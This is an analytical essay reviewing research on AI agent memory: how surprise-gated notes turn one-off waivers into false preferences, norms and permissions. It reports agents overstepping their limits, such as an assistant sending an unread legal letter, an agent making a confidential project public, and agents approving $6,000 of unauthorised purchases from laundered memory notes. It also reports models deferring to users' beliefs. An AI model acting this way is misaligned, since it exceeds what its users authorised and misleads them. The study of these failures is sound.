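An unusual request becomes a false belief when an agent remembers the request, loses the reason for it, and later treats it as a standing preference. Several teams have measured how strongly a stored preference affects an agent's behavior, but not how often a surprise gate would create a false preference, so that part of the account is an inference from how memory systems work.

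### From a rushed quotation to an unread letter

Suppose that one afternoon in March the office user tells her assistant to send a client a quotation without showing her the draft, because the client stops accepting bids in ten minutes. Two months later, the assistant sends her landlord's solicitor a letter that she has never read. The two events could be connected like this:

1. The surprise gate stores the March request, because she nearly always checks her drafts.
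2. The note leaves out the deadline, or a later summary drops it.
3. A language model rewrites "she said to send the quotation at once" as "the user prefers messages to go out without review".
4. In May she asks for a letter to the solicitor about her lease. The assistant searches its memory for how she likes messages sent and finds the note.
5. The assistant sends the letter without showing it to her.

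Each step looks harmless when it happens. The request was real, and a note about sending messages does seem relevant to sending a letter. People who see someone act out of character tend to look for a reason, but a one-line note may have no room for it. (Whether the March order also gave the assistant permission to skip later checks is a separate question about rules.)

The middle steps do happen in ordinary memory systems. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who mentioned personal habits in conversation, and three widely used memory frameworks selected what to store. The frameworks frequently removed the personal context and recorded the habits as general instructions. They then retrieved these instructions for unrelated work because some of the wording was similar.

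*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned many entries even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed before. Systems that summarised conversations or built up a picture of the user also led to more misuse of personal information than simple retrieval did. This fits the idea that rewording does harm, although the systems differed in other ways too.

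Most exceptions may do no damage, because the process can stop at any step, but a user makes many of them. Suppose each of the four steps after storage has an even chance of happening. A stored exception then leads to a wrong action one time in 16. If the gate stores 27 independent exceptions, the chance that at least one leads to a wrong action is about 82 per cent.

### Why a missing deadline changes the inferred preference

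When an agent rewrites a request as a preference, it infers what a user wants from what she did. Machine learning researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning* because it starts with actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the method as inverting a model of rational choice.

The model usually assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they tend to choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a standard formula for this:

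P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here c is the person's choice, C is the set of options she had, and r(c) is how much she values c, given her preferences θ. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. β sets how reliably she picks the option she values most, and at β = 0 she chooses at random. The agent can then use Bayes' theorem to update its estimate of θ after each choice.

Suppose a new assistant thinks the user is equally likely to value checking a draft 3.5 units more than sending it at once or 3.5 units less. With β at 1, she would send at once 3 per cent of the time in the first case and 97 per cent in the second. A single order to send at once therefore raises the assistant's probability that she prefers not to check first from 50 to 97 per cent.

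When the deadline is included, checking the draft would lose the bid, which is 10 units worse for her whatever she thinks of checking. She would then choose to send at once more than 99 per cent of the time in either case, so her order is almost no evidence about her preferences, and the probability stays at about 50 per cent. If the assistant's memory no longer includes the deadline, the only explanations left in the model are her preferences and chance, and her preferences are a much better explanation.

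A record of her habit would also correct the mistake. In this model, a request to check counts exactly as much as an order to send at once, in the opposite direction, so 970 checks would outweigh 30 immediate sends. But the gated store described earlier holds 27 immediate sends and 19 checks. Treated as a fair sample, those records favour the wrong conclusion by more than a trillion to one, much as they did in the earlier comparison of two rates. If the notes had recorded that all 27 sends were due to deadlines, the 19 checks would have been enough to reach the right answer. The belief goes this badly wrong only if the assistant loses both the routine and the reasons, which can happen when a careless summary follows a surprise gate.

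Freedman and colleagues study what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. An assistant that doesn't know about a user's deadline makes the same mistake when it assumes she had time to check her draft before sending it.

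In the worst cases, this kind of mistake made the robot believe the opposite of the truth. The largest losses came when the best option existed only in the robot's assumptions and the assumed options also differed from the real ones in other ways. But in simulations with randomly chosen options, the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot's beliefs rarely changed enough to alter its best plan.

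Steinhardt and Evans's post on inverse reinforcement learning with faulty models gives examples in which other facts are missing. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes that he knew it was closed, it may conclude that he wanted a walk. In another, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper, while a model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

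Recording deadlines would therefore remove only one source of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. A language model that summarises notes doesn't run these equations, but it still can't attribute a request to a deadline that the note leaves out.

### How often does an exception signal a change?

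An agent would do little harm by treating exceptions as changes of mind if most of them were. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) uses records from the web to measure how often people return to their earlier behaviour. In its example, a fantasy fan gives three stars out of five to a guide to drawing fantasy art, which could mean that the reader is losing interest in fantasy. The reader then gives five stars to a fantasy novel and three to another drawing guide, so the low rating was about drawing guides.

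Low ratings of a genre that the user usually rated highly made up 6.3 per cent of Amazon book ratings. After 64 per cent of these low ratings, the user gave the same genre four stars or more within the next ten interactions. The same happened after 78 per cent of high ratings, which is a useful baseline because a user may stop giving a genre high ratings just by reading something else for a while.

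A low rating therefore roughly doubles the odds that no high rating follows soon. We can crudely estimate how many low ratings reflect a real change by assuming that readers who have gone off a genre give it no high ratings in the next ten interactions, and that all other readers carry on as they would after a high rating. On those assumptions, the share is about 18 per cent, though some of those ratings may come from readers who were less keen on the genre to begin with. A low rating is some evidence that a reader's taste has reversed, but it seldom means a reversal.

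Kim and colleagues' other two datasets cover behaviour that was new for the user but didn't contradict anything earlier. When people tagged films, 23 per cent of the tags were new to them. Of these new tags, 63 per cent appeared again later, compared with 77 per cent of tags they had already used. On question-and-answer sites, 12 per cent of questions were in a community new to the user. Of these new communities, 55 per cent appeared again, compared with 88 per cent of familiar ones. In both datasets, users repeated more than half of their new choices, although the figure for tags may overstate lasting interest because there were only 15 tags to choose from.

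Readers also differ in how often they return to high ratings after an unexpected low one. Among 833 readers with at least two unexpected low ratings, the middle half did so between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. Part of that spread is chance, since each reader had only a few such ratings.

A surprise gate could lose the evidence that a reader's low rating of a fantasy book was an exception. It would store the low rating because it was unexpected, but it might drop the high ratings that followed, because the system would expect those unless the low rating had already changed its predictions. If the predictions come from one part of the system and the notes are kept in another, the predictions could stay right while the notes record that the reader no longer likes fantasy.

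### Keeping an open question out of the profile

Kim and colleagues built a system, UAPM, that can hold back an interpretation until more evidence arrives. It keeps three sets of written notes on each user:

- The profile holds claims with enough support to use. The system labels each claim either as general or as true only in a named situation.
- The buffer holds possible interpretations, the evidence for and against each one, and what would settle the matter.
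- The rulebook holds rules for this particular user, such as how much evidence a claim needs before it enters the profile.

Only the profile reaches the model that makes predictions or answers questions. A second model, the manager, reads all three sets of notes. After every one to five interactions, it compares the predictions with what the user did. It can then add, edit or delete notes, or promote an interpretation from the buffer to the profile.

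In the office example, the profile would still list checking drafts as a general habit. The buffer might hold a note that the user sent a quotation at once in March, which could reflect a new preference or just the deadline. The note might add that an order without a deadline would help show which. If she later did the same for another closing bid, the manager could add a situational claim to the profile that she skips the check when a bid is about to close. That claim would not change how the agent handles the solicitor's letter.

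Deciding when to hold back is hard to learn from immediate results because the benefit may come several steps later. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the manager with a teacher model that had access to each user's later actions. The teacher guided the manager's choices during training, but the finished manager had only past and present information. Results were worse on all three tasks when the teacher didn't have access to the later actions.

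The system predicted book ratings, predicted film tags and answered questions. The table shows its results with and without its parts, over all predictions and over those soon after an ambiguous event, such as an unexpected low rating. A lower rating error is better, and higher figures are better for the other two tasks.

| Version | Rating error, all | Rating error, after ambiguity | Tags correct, all | Tags correct, after ambiguity | Answer score, all | Answer score, after ambiguity |
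|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.580 | 0.687 | 53.1% | 49.7% | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| No buffer | 0.590 | 0.719 | 48.6% | 46.2% | 0.390 | 0.366 |
| No rulebook | 0.604 | 0.731 | 48.5% | 46.2% | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| Neither | 0.596 | 0.734 | 48.2% | 45.6% | 0.383 | 0.389 |

The best competing methods with a profile of the same size scored 0.594, 50.6 per cent and 0.402 over all predictions. UAPM's lead is consistent but modest. Removing the buffer hurt performance on books about three times as much after an ambiguous event as it did overall, and on answers about twice as much. This suggests that the buffer works for the reason its designers intended. On film tags, removing it hurt performance no more after such events than it did overall. But on one measure that penalises large errors more heavily, book predictions over the whole test were slightly better without the buffer.

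Some of the gain comes from having extra space for notes. When Kim and colleagues replaced the buffer and rulebook with one unstructured notepad of the same total size, 50.4 per cent of tags were correct, about halfway between the results for the full system and the version with neither.

The manager hardly ever promoted an interpretation unchanged. On the book data, it added 942 interpretations to the buffer, promoted 21 and still held 739 at the end. It cited buffer notes in 15 per cent of its changes to the profile, so the buffer served mostly as a store of evidence. No user's history here had more than 105 interactions, and a system that ran for years would need a way to clear out interpretations that are never resolved. Kim and colleagues trained only one manager for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

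UAPM's manager reads every interaction, including the routine ones that a surprise gate would filter out. With a gated memory, the same buffer would have less evidence to settle its open questions.

### How strongly notes affect what an agent does

Other researchers have tested what happens once a misleading or irrelevant note is in an agent's memory, but none of them selected memories by surprise. For a surprise-gated memory, their benchmarks therefore support only the last step, from a stored note to a wrong action.

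Dabas and colleagues tested whether notes about a user's private life would change how an agent did professional tasks. In one of their 105 invented scenarios, the user's memories include a habit of skimming novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The merging tool has a setting for how thoroughly to validate the data. An agent may choose "quick" over "comprehensive" because the user skims novels, even though the habit has no bearing on the task.

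For each scenario, researchers ran the agent with no memories, with neutral memories, and with five or six memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how many important settings were worse than the ones the agent chose without memories. Across eight models, 5 to 12 per cent of these settings were worse with neutral memories, and 38 to 83 per cent were worse with memories that showed a trait.

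These are worst-case figures. Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible, and they warn that the results don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" in both a memory and a tool setting. When they gave each scenario memories written for a different one, the gap between these memories and neutral ones fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

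The same weakness exists in real tools. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10 per cent as having settings that a user's traits might affect. Dabas and colleagues then tried to cause errors using copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent made a confidential code project public because of memories that the user had a relaxed attitude to risk.

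Researchers also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Biased memories describing how someone lives shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as to be quick or cheap. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

A single note can have an effect. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the maximum drift. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether a stored preference leads models to leave out information that a user needs for a decision. A single preference buried in a long memory usually kept at least half of its effect, though in Gemini it kept 49 per cent. Notes about who the user was, such as that they had left school at 15, had little effect. This suggests that rewriting an event as a preference is particularly risky.

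### Why irrelevant preferences are hard to ignore

Conversational assistants have the same problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. The assistant recommends fast tracks. The paper tests whether people and models can tell if a preference should dominate the answer, support it or have no part in it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. Four language models did so between 6 and 38 per cent of the time, even though they were instructed to consider whether each memory applied.

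Feng and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to "attraction bias", a tendency to reuse and amplify words and styles already in the context. When a user asked for a present for a cat, unrelated preferences in memory made words such as "lively" and "reunion" more probable, which pushed the answer towards a party. The evidence is thin for their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, because the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score. GPT-5, the newest of the four, is also well behind current models.

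The proposed remedy uses inverse inference again, this time on the request itself. The system lists what the user might want, then estimates how she would have phrased her request in each case. If she had wanted music with a strong beat, she would probably have mentioned it or asked for something other than help with sleep. When memory held several preferences, this method judged all of them correctly 24 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the next best method in the comparison. It also fixed about 80 per cent of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

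*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases. In 200 of them, the memory held facts from one part of a user's life that were irrelevant to a question about another. The median model let such facts distort its answer in 53 per cent of these cases. In another 200, the memory held the user's beliefs or self-image, and the median model deferred to them instead of being objective in about 97 per cent of cases.

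Both figures are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any one of a model's three answers was bad. The failure rate for a single answer to the unrelated questions therefore lies between 18 and 53 per cent. Failure rates on those questions ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3, so the problem isn't inherent in having a memory.

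OP-Bench compares the same models with and without memory, using 1,700 questions based on the long LoCoMo dialogues. Models lose points for irrelevant personal remarks, undue agreement with the user and repetitive answers. Adding a memory system lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, which summarises what it knows. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved memories, on average, more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

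The benchmarks above rely on researchers' or models' judgements about when personal information is out of place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 users to compare pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with notes about the user and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without it 41.9 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. When the instructions encouraged the model to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. With Claude Opus 5, people preferred the answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent. Automatic judges chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on such judges could make an assistant worse without noticing.

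### When a mistake becomes a precedent

Acting on a false belief can create more evidence for it. Many agents store the tasks they have completed and use similar ones as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. If the stored output was wrong, the agent often repeated the error and could then store it as another example.

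Xiong and colleagues tested agents that answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path and identified attacks on a network. The hospital agent got 13.0 per cent of its answers right when it stored everything it did, 38.9 per cent when it stored only correct work and 16.9 per cent when it had a fixed set of 100 examples. The driving agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 32.5, 50.9 and 40.5 per cent, but the network agent's three results were within about three points of each other. The researchers used the known right answers to decide which work was correct, as a stand-in for feedback from a person.

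The solicitor's letter could become a precedent in this way. Once it is stored in memory as an example of how to handle legal correspondence, the assistant might send the next legal letter unread, even if somebody deleted the note from March.

A surprise gate could help here. The assistant would soon predict its own behaviour, so the gate would store few repetitions of the mistake. A complaint from the user would be unexpected, so the gate would probably keep it. But she can complain only if she finds out that the assistant sent a letter without showing it to her.

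### Missing a real change of mind

An agent can also be too slow to accept that a user has changed. Suppose the office user hires a deputy to check her messages, and from then on wants the assistant to send them immediately. An assistant that treats each order to send as one more exception will keep showing her drafts she no longer wants to see.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning has this weakness because it assumes a person's way of acting stays the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped that assumption. In some small examples, they found a machine could infer more from watching someone who was still learning than from someone who was noisily rational. They also found evidence that a wrong model of the person could lead to poor inferences.

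Kim and colleagues' results show that never updating a profile can increase error. After an unexpected low rating, a profile that a model wrote once and never revised had an average error of 0.84 stars, compared with 0.69 for UAPM. But careless updating can be worse than none. On film tags and question answering, every method that wrote a profile once did better overall than every competing method that kept revising it.

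Attempts to stop agents from overusing memory can also make them miss useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried retrieving only memories that closely matched the question. Raising the required similarity from 0 to 60 per cent cut failures on unrelated questions from 50 per cent to none, but failures on questions where the memory was useful rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant memories. The filter removed every misleading memory from their own scenarios, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61 per cent of the memories the agent needed.

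*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) examined one decision about whether an agent should contact a user unprompted at work. All four memory systems had stored the user's objection, but only one showed it to the agent. Across the study, three of the systems scored about 50 per cent at choosing how users liked to interact, no better than an agent without memory.

Agents seem to overuse the notes they see, while the systems that choose those notes often leave out ones the agents need. Matching topics is not enough to tell which notes apply. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

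The pattern of recent requests can help the assistant tell a change of habit from an exception. Suppose the assistant knows that the office user normally sends 3 per cent of messages immediately, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has just switched to sending 97 per cent immediately. One order to send immediately raises that probability to about 25 per cent, a second in a row raises it to 91 per cent, and a third to 99.7 per cent. The assistant would be right to treat the first order as a probable exception and the third as a probable change, unless the same deadline prompted all three.

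This works only if the assistant knows the orders came in a row. Three orders to send immediately, with a hundred checks between them, are consistent with her old habit. If the memory store dropped the checks, the orders would look consecutive. Dates on the notes would help only if the assistant also knew how many other requests she had made in between.

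## What happens to an agent's grasp of norms when ordinary compliance goes unrecorded?

An agent that stores mainly what surprises it tends to see norms as weaker than they are. A norm is a shared standard of conduct, and most people in a group that has one follow it most of the time. The agent's predictor learns to predict this compliance, so a surprise gate stores little of it but keeps the breaches and waivers. After a year in an office where contracts normally stay within the team, an assistant might have notes on the four that colleagues sent outside and none on the other 196.

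The same selection distorts an agent's beliefs about a single user. But an agent can learn a user's habits from her actions, while it has to learn many norms by noticing that there are things nobody does.

### What people do and what they approve of

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished two kinds of norm that can conflict. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. In some offices, for instance, nearly everyone reads email during meetings even though nearly everyone thinks it's rude.

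A surprise-gated memory makes breaches look more common than they are, so an agent relying on it misjudges the descriptive norm. It can also hide disapproval. If a note about a breach leaves out how people reacted, a reader may assume that nobody minded, and a note about a waiver can look like a general permission. Accurate counts would fix only the descriptive error. An assistant that knew how many contracts left the team still couldn't tell whether people objected to sending them out or just rarely had a reason to.

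### Signs in the Petrified Forest

A field experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park tested how information about each kind of norm affects behaviour. Visitors were taking an estimated ton or more of petrified wood a month. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths for two hours at a time, on weekends over five weeks. They rotated four signs among the paths and counted the missing pieces. A total of 2,655 visitors passed through.

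| Message on the sign | Kind of norm | Marked pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Descriptive | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 1.67% |

Theft was highest under the sign about many past visitors removing wood, and significantly higher than under the other three signs combined (4.00 per cent). However, the two descriptive signs did not differ significantly from each other, and the numbers were small, with 19 of 240 pieces disappearing under one and 15 of 300 under the other. The analysis also counted pieces instead of people, although one visitor could take several.

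Retellings sometimes go beyond the data. A textbook caption from the publisher Macmillan says that visitors took more wood with the sign than without one, but the 2006 paper reports no condition without a sign. Another field experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a theft rate of 2.1 per cent in its control condition, but that figure can't be used for the missing comparison because it comes from a different study.

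The experiment tested what people do after reading a sign, which differs from what an agent concludes from its notes. The park's own signs are a closer parallel. They told visitors that the park lost 14 tons of wood a year to theft, mostly one small piece at a time. Cialdini and colleagues accept that this was accurate, but point out that fewer than 5 per cent of visitors took anything. With about a million visitors a year, a small minority could take that much wood. The signs reported the thefts but left out the visitors who took nothing, just as a memory that stores only breaches leaves out ordinary compliance.

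### What an unbroken vase can show

Things that never happen can be good evidence of what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to tell the robot to avoid it. But she has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which is evidence that she doesn't want it broken.

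Their algorithm considers different things Alice might care about. For each one, it works out all the ways she could have acted before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that would leave the room as it is now:

P(room now | what she values) = Σ P(past, room now | what she values)

where the sum runs over every possible past. It then picks the values that make the present room most probable. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot infers that she does care and walks around it.

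The inference gets stronger the longer the vase stays intact. If a careless person had a 5 per cent chance of knocking it over each day, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of surviving 30 days and a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a spotless carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

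An intact vase is evidence that someone wants it intact only if they could have broken it. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a place Alice had no reason to go, the algorithm learned almost nothing about it, and the robot broke it. The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been in the environment. When the algorithm assumed too long a period, it still learned what to avoid but misjudged what she wanted done. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has had a few minutes to pick them, but that she isn't interested in them if she has had all day.

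An intact vase is evidence that people have avoided breaking it, because it would have stayed broken. A few things in an office provide similar evidence. For example, an assistant can see that a folder of contracts has no outside readers on its access list, regardless of what its memory has dropped. But nothing in the office shows that people asked before they forwarded a draft, so the assistant depends on records of uneventful days to learn norms of that kind.

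### Learning rules by watching others

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that learn norms by watching others. In their simulated world, agents eat apples, clean a river and have their own territories. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's land. A newcomer started with 68 possible norms, considered each one unlikely, and assumed that everyone shared the same norms. After each action it saw, it updated its belief in each norm using Bayes' theorem.

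An agent that walks past a neighbour's apples gives up food, which is easier to explain if a norm forbids taking the apples. The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, although nobody punished anyone.

In the contracts example, a surprise gate would reverse what the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant initially thinks the team is as likely as not to have a rule against sending contracts outside. Colleagues would send out 2 per cent of contracts with the rule and 20 per cent without it. Each contract that stays inside therefore multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, and each one that goes out divides them by ten. If every contract is an independent test, the full record of 196 contracts kept inside and 4 sent out favours a rule by more than ten trillion to one. If the gate stores only the four that went out, the record favours the absence of a rule by 10,000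 to one.

Some of Oldenburg and Tan's own results fit this. They ran a version in which old agents died and new ones replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the population forgot all of its obligations, even with lives of 600 steps. Obligations such as cleaning the river applied only to certain agents at certain times, so newcomers saw fewer examples. (The agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and sometimes gave up on an obligation halfway through.)

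A learner can also infer false norms from regular behaviour. With five real norms, the newcomer came to believe in 83 per cent of them on average, but only about a third of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, and others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. An assistant with a perfect record of an office could make the same mistake about anything people there happen not to do.

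### How language model agents learn norms

Language model agents seem to learn little from watching others comply. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into simulated places, such as a café, where everyone was subject to an arbitrary hidden norm, such as avoiding a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the norm got a red cross that everyone could see for one step. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm, then had to finish new tasks without breaking it.

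Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 55.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 44.0 per cent, but it rose to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so inferring the norm was much harder for it than following one. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw other agents break this nonexistent rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised its belief only after receiving a penalty itself.

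The memory in this test was itself selective, because the models saw only their last ten steps and a permanent list of violations. Evidence of compliance therefore soon disappeared, but that can't be the whole explanation. The 173 moves came within 56 steps, so about 30 of them were in view at a typical moment. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a permanent record of compliance would help. They trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its success on new norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

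In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), remembering ordinary exchanges wasn't enough for an agent to learn a group's norms. A newcomer joined a group of agents who discussed exam questions but answered "No response." to anyone who broke a hidden rule about writing style. Given only a record of the last ten debates, the newcomer mostly failed to follow the rule, even when it used a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a step that looked specifically for the group's rules helped considerably.

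But the newcomers also copied personal quirks. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, and the newcomer decided that it also had to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were individual members' habits. Newcomers kept copying quirks even when doing so used up a strict word limit. Stronger models may be better at telling norms from quirks. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and still succeeded every time on six of the eight.

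### When a breach teaches the rule

A surprise gate does keep some of the best evidence about norms, because people often react when someone breaks one. Li and colleagues call sanctions direct evidence of what a community forbids, and Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction both shows that a norm exists and gives people a reason to follow it.

Suppose a colleague called Sam sends a draft contract to a supplier on Tuesday, and on Thursday the head of the team tells him never to do it again. The assistant starts with the same even odds and the same 2 and 20 per cent as before. Say that a team with the rule would rebuke 60 per cent of breaches, and a team without it would object to 1 per cent of such emails for some other reason. What the assistant should conclude depends on how much of the story it stored:

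| What the assistant stored | Probability that there is a rule |
|---|---|
| Sam sent the draft and the head of the team rebuked him | 86% |
| Sam sent the draft | 9% |
| Sam sent the draft and nobody objected | 4% |

This one event, recorded with the rebuke, is about as much evidence for the norm as nine contracts that stayed inside the team. If the note leaves out the rebuke, the same event looks like evidence against the norm, and a model that assumes nobody objected will be even more wrong.

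The rebuke could easily be missing from the assistant's memory, since it came two days later, perhaps in a conversation the assistant had no access to. A gate that scores each message separately might also keep the unusual email and drop an ordinary reply such as "check with me next time". The momentum in Titans was meant to capture what follows a surprise, but it works over neighbouring tokens and wouldn't span two days.

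Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested something close to the difference between the first and last rows. They asked twelve models to recommend suppliers under an environmental regulation, where certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, this rose to 92 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 12 to 80 per cent. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models, at 41 and 28 percentage points. The models may have been updating their estimate of the risk, so the result doesn't prove that they learned a norm, but it does show that compliance can depend heavily on whether a report of a breach includes the penalty.

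Even a recorded rebuke may be hard to interpret. Wynn and colleagues note that people often punish breaches with silence or avoidance, without explaining which rule was broken. If the head of the team had been cold to Sam all week without saying why, the assistant would have to guess whether the problem was the contract, the supplier or the hour he sent it. Records of ordinary activity would help. If colleagues write to that supplier every day and send emails late at night without trouble, the contract is the most likely cause. GPT-5.6 Sol could have used the 173 unpunished moves in the same way.

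### When one waiver becomes a standing permission

The office user's order in March to send one quotation unseen also raises a question about permission. Whatever she prefers, the assistant needs to know what she has allowed it to do. A permission has a scope: it covers certain actions, for certain people, until a certain time. She can grant a standing permission in one clear sentence, while a single waiver covers only the case at hand. (A hundred waivers might eventually amount to a custom.)

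A note about a waiver can preserve the rule if its wording implies that the rule exists. A notice offering free parking on Sundays implies that drivers pay on other days, and "she said to send this one without showing her" implies that the assistant normally has to show her. But "the user approved sending without review" doesn't imply that review is normally required. If the gate has also left the routine checks unrecorded, the memory contains an exception with no trace of the rule.

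*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measures how often an agent's memory creates false permissions. One model read an organisation's messages and wrote notes on who could do what. Another then handled requests using only those notes. In one example, a buyer had permission to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a manager later restricted this to lunches. A purchasing record then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That description ended up in the notes, and the agent approved $6,000 of refreshments that nobody had authorised.

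When the model updated structured notes a few messages at a time, the agents carried out 27.7 per cent of unauthorised requests on average. That fell to 0.8 per cent when the model read the full history at once before writing the notes. The acting model offered almost no protection against false permissions in the notes, acting on them 99.0 per cent of the time. After the researchers corrected the notes, it acted on 1 request in 390.

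The notes also recorded actions as permissions. Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history each time the agent made a decision, then let the first model update its notes. It recorded 171 permissions based only on these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Some of these lines recorded that the agent had declined a request. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points overall, and the agents also refused more legitimate requests.

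None of these memories used a surprise gate. Most of the errors in purchasing and finance came from misreading new messages, and showing the model similar older messages didn't help. A gate could add to the problem by keeping unusual grants of permission and dropping the routine requests for approval that show the limits of those grants, but nobody has measured this. Few systems can correct such errors later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions and almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

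### One memory for people with different customs

An assistant may serve several principals at once. Suppose the sales team sends 900 of an office's 1,000 files unencrypted, and the legal team encrypts the other 100. A predictor trained on the whole office assigns a 90% probability to a file being unencrypted. If the gate keeps each file with a probability equal to the prediction error, it will store about 90 from each team. Without team labels, the assistant could conclude from these records that people in this office encrypt half their files, which is true of neither team. If each record names the team, the same 180 records show that sales sends its files unencrypted and legal encrypts them.

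Labeling each preference with its owner doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep users' preferences separate. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents could see several users' labeled preferences, and one set of instructions prohibited copying another person's choices, but agents still sometimes copied them. In one case, the user's notes specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the memory also showed that someone else had ordered the same drink hot. In other cases, agents named files according to another user's convention and broke the rule of the person they were working for.

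Pooling also has benefits, which makes the problem easy to miss. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests whether agents remember each user's requirements for a document, such as its filename and section order, after hearing them once. It warns that a memory of lessons shared between users can improve task success while losing how each person wants the work done. *GateMem* (2026) found that memory designs that did well on ordinary recall tests were brittle when several principals shared them.

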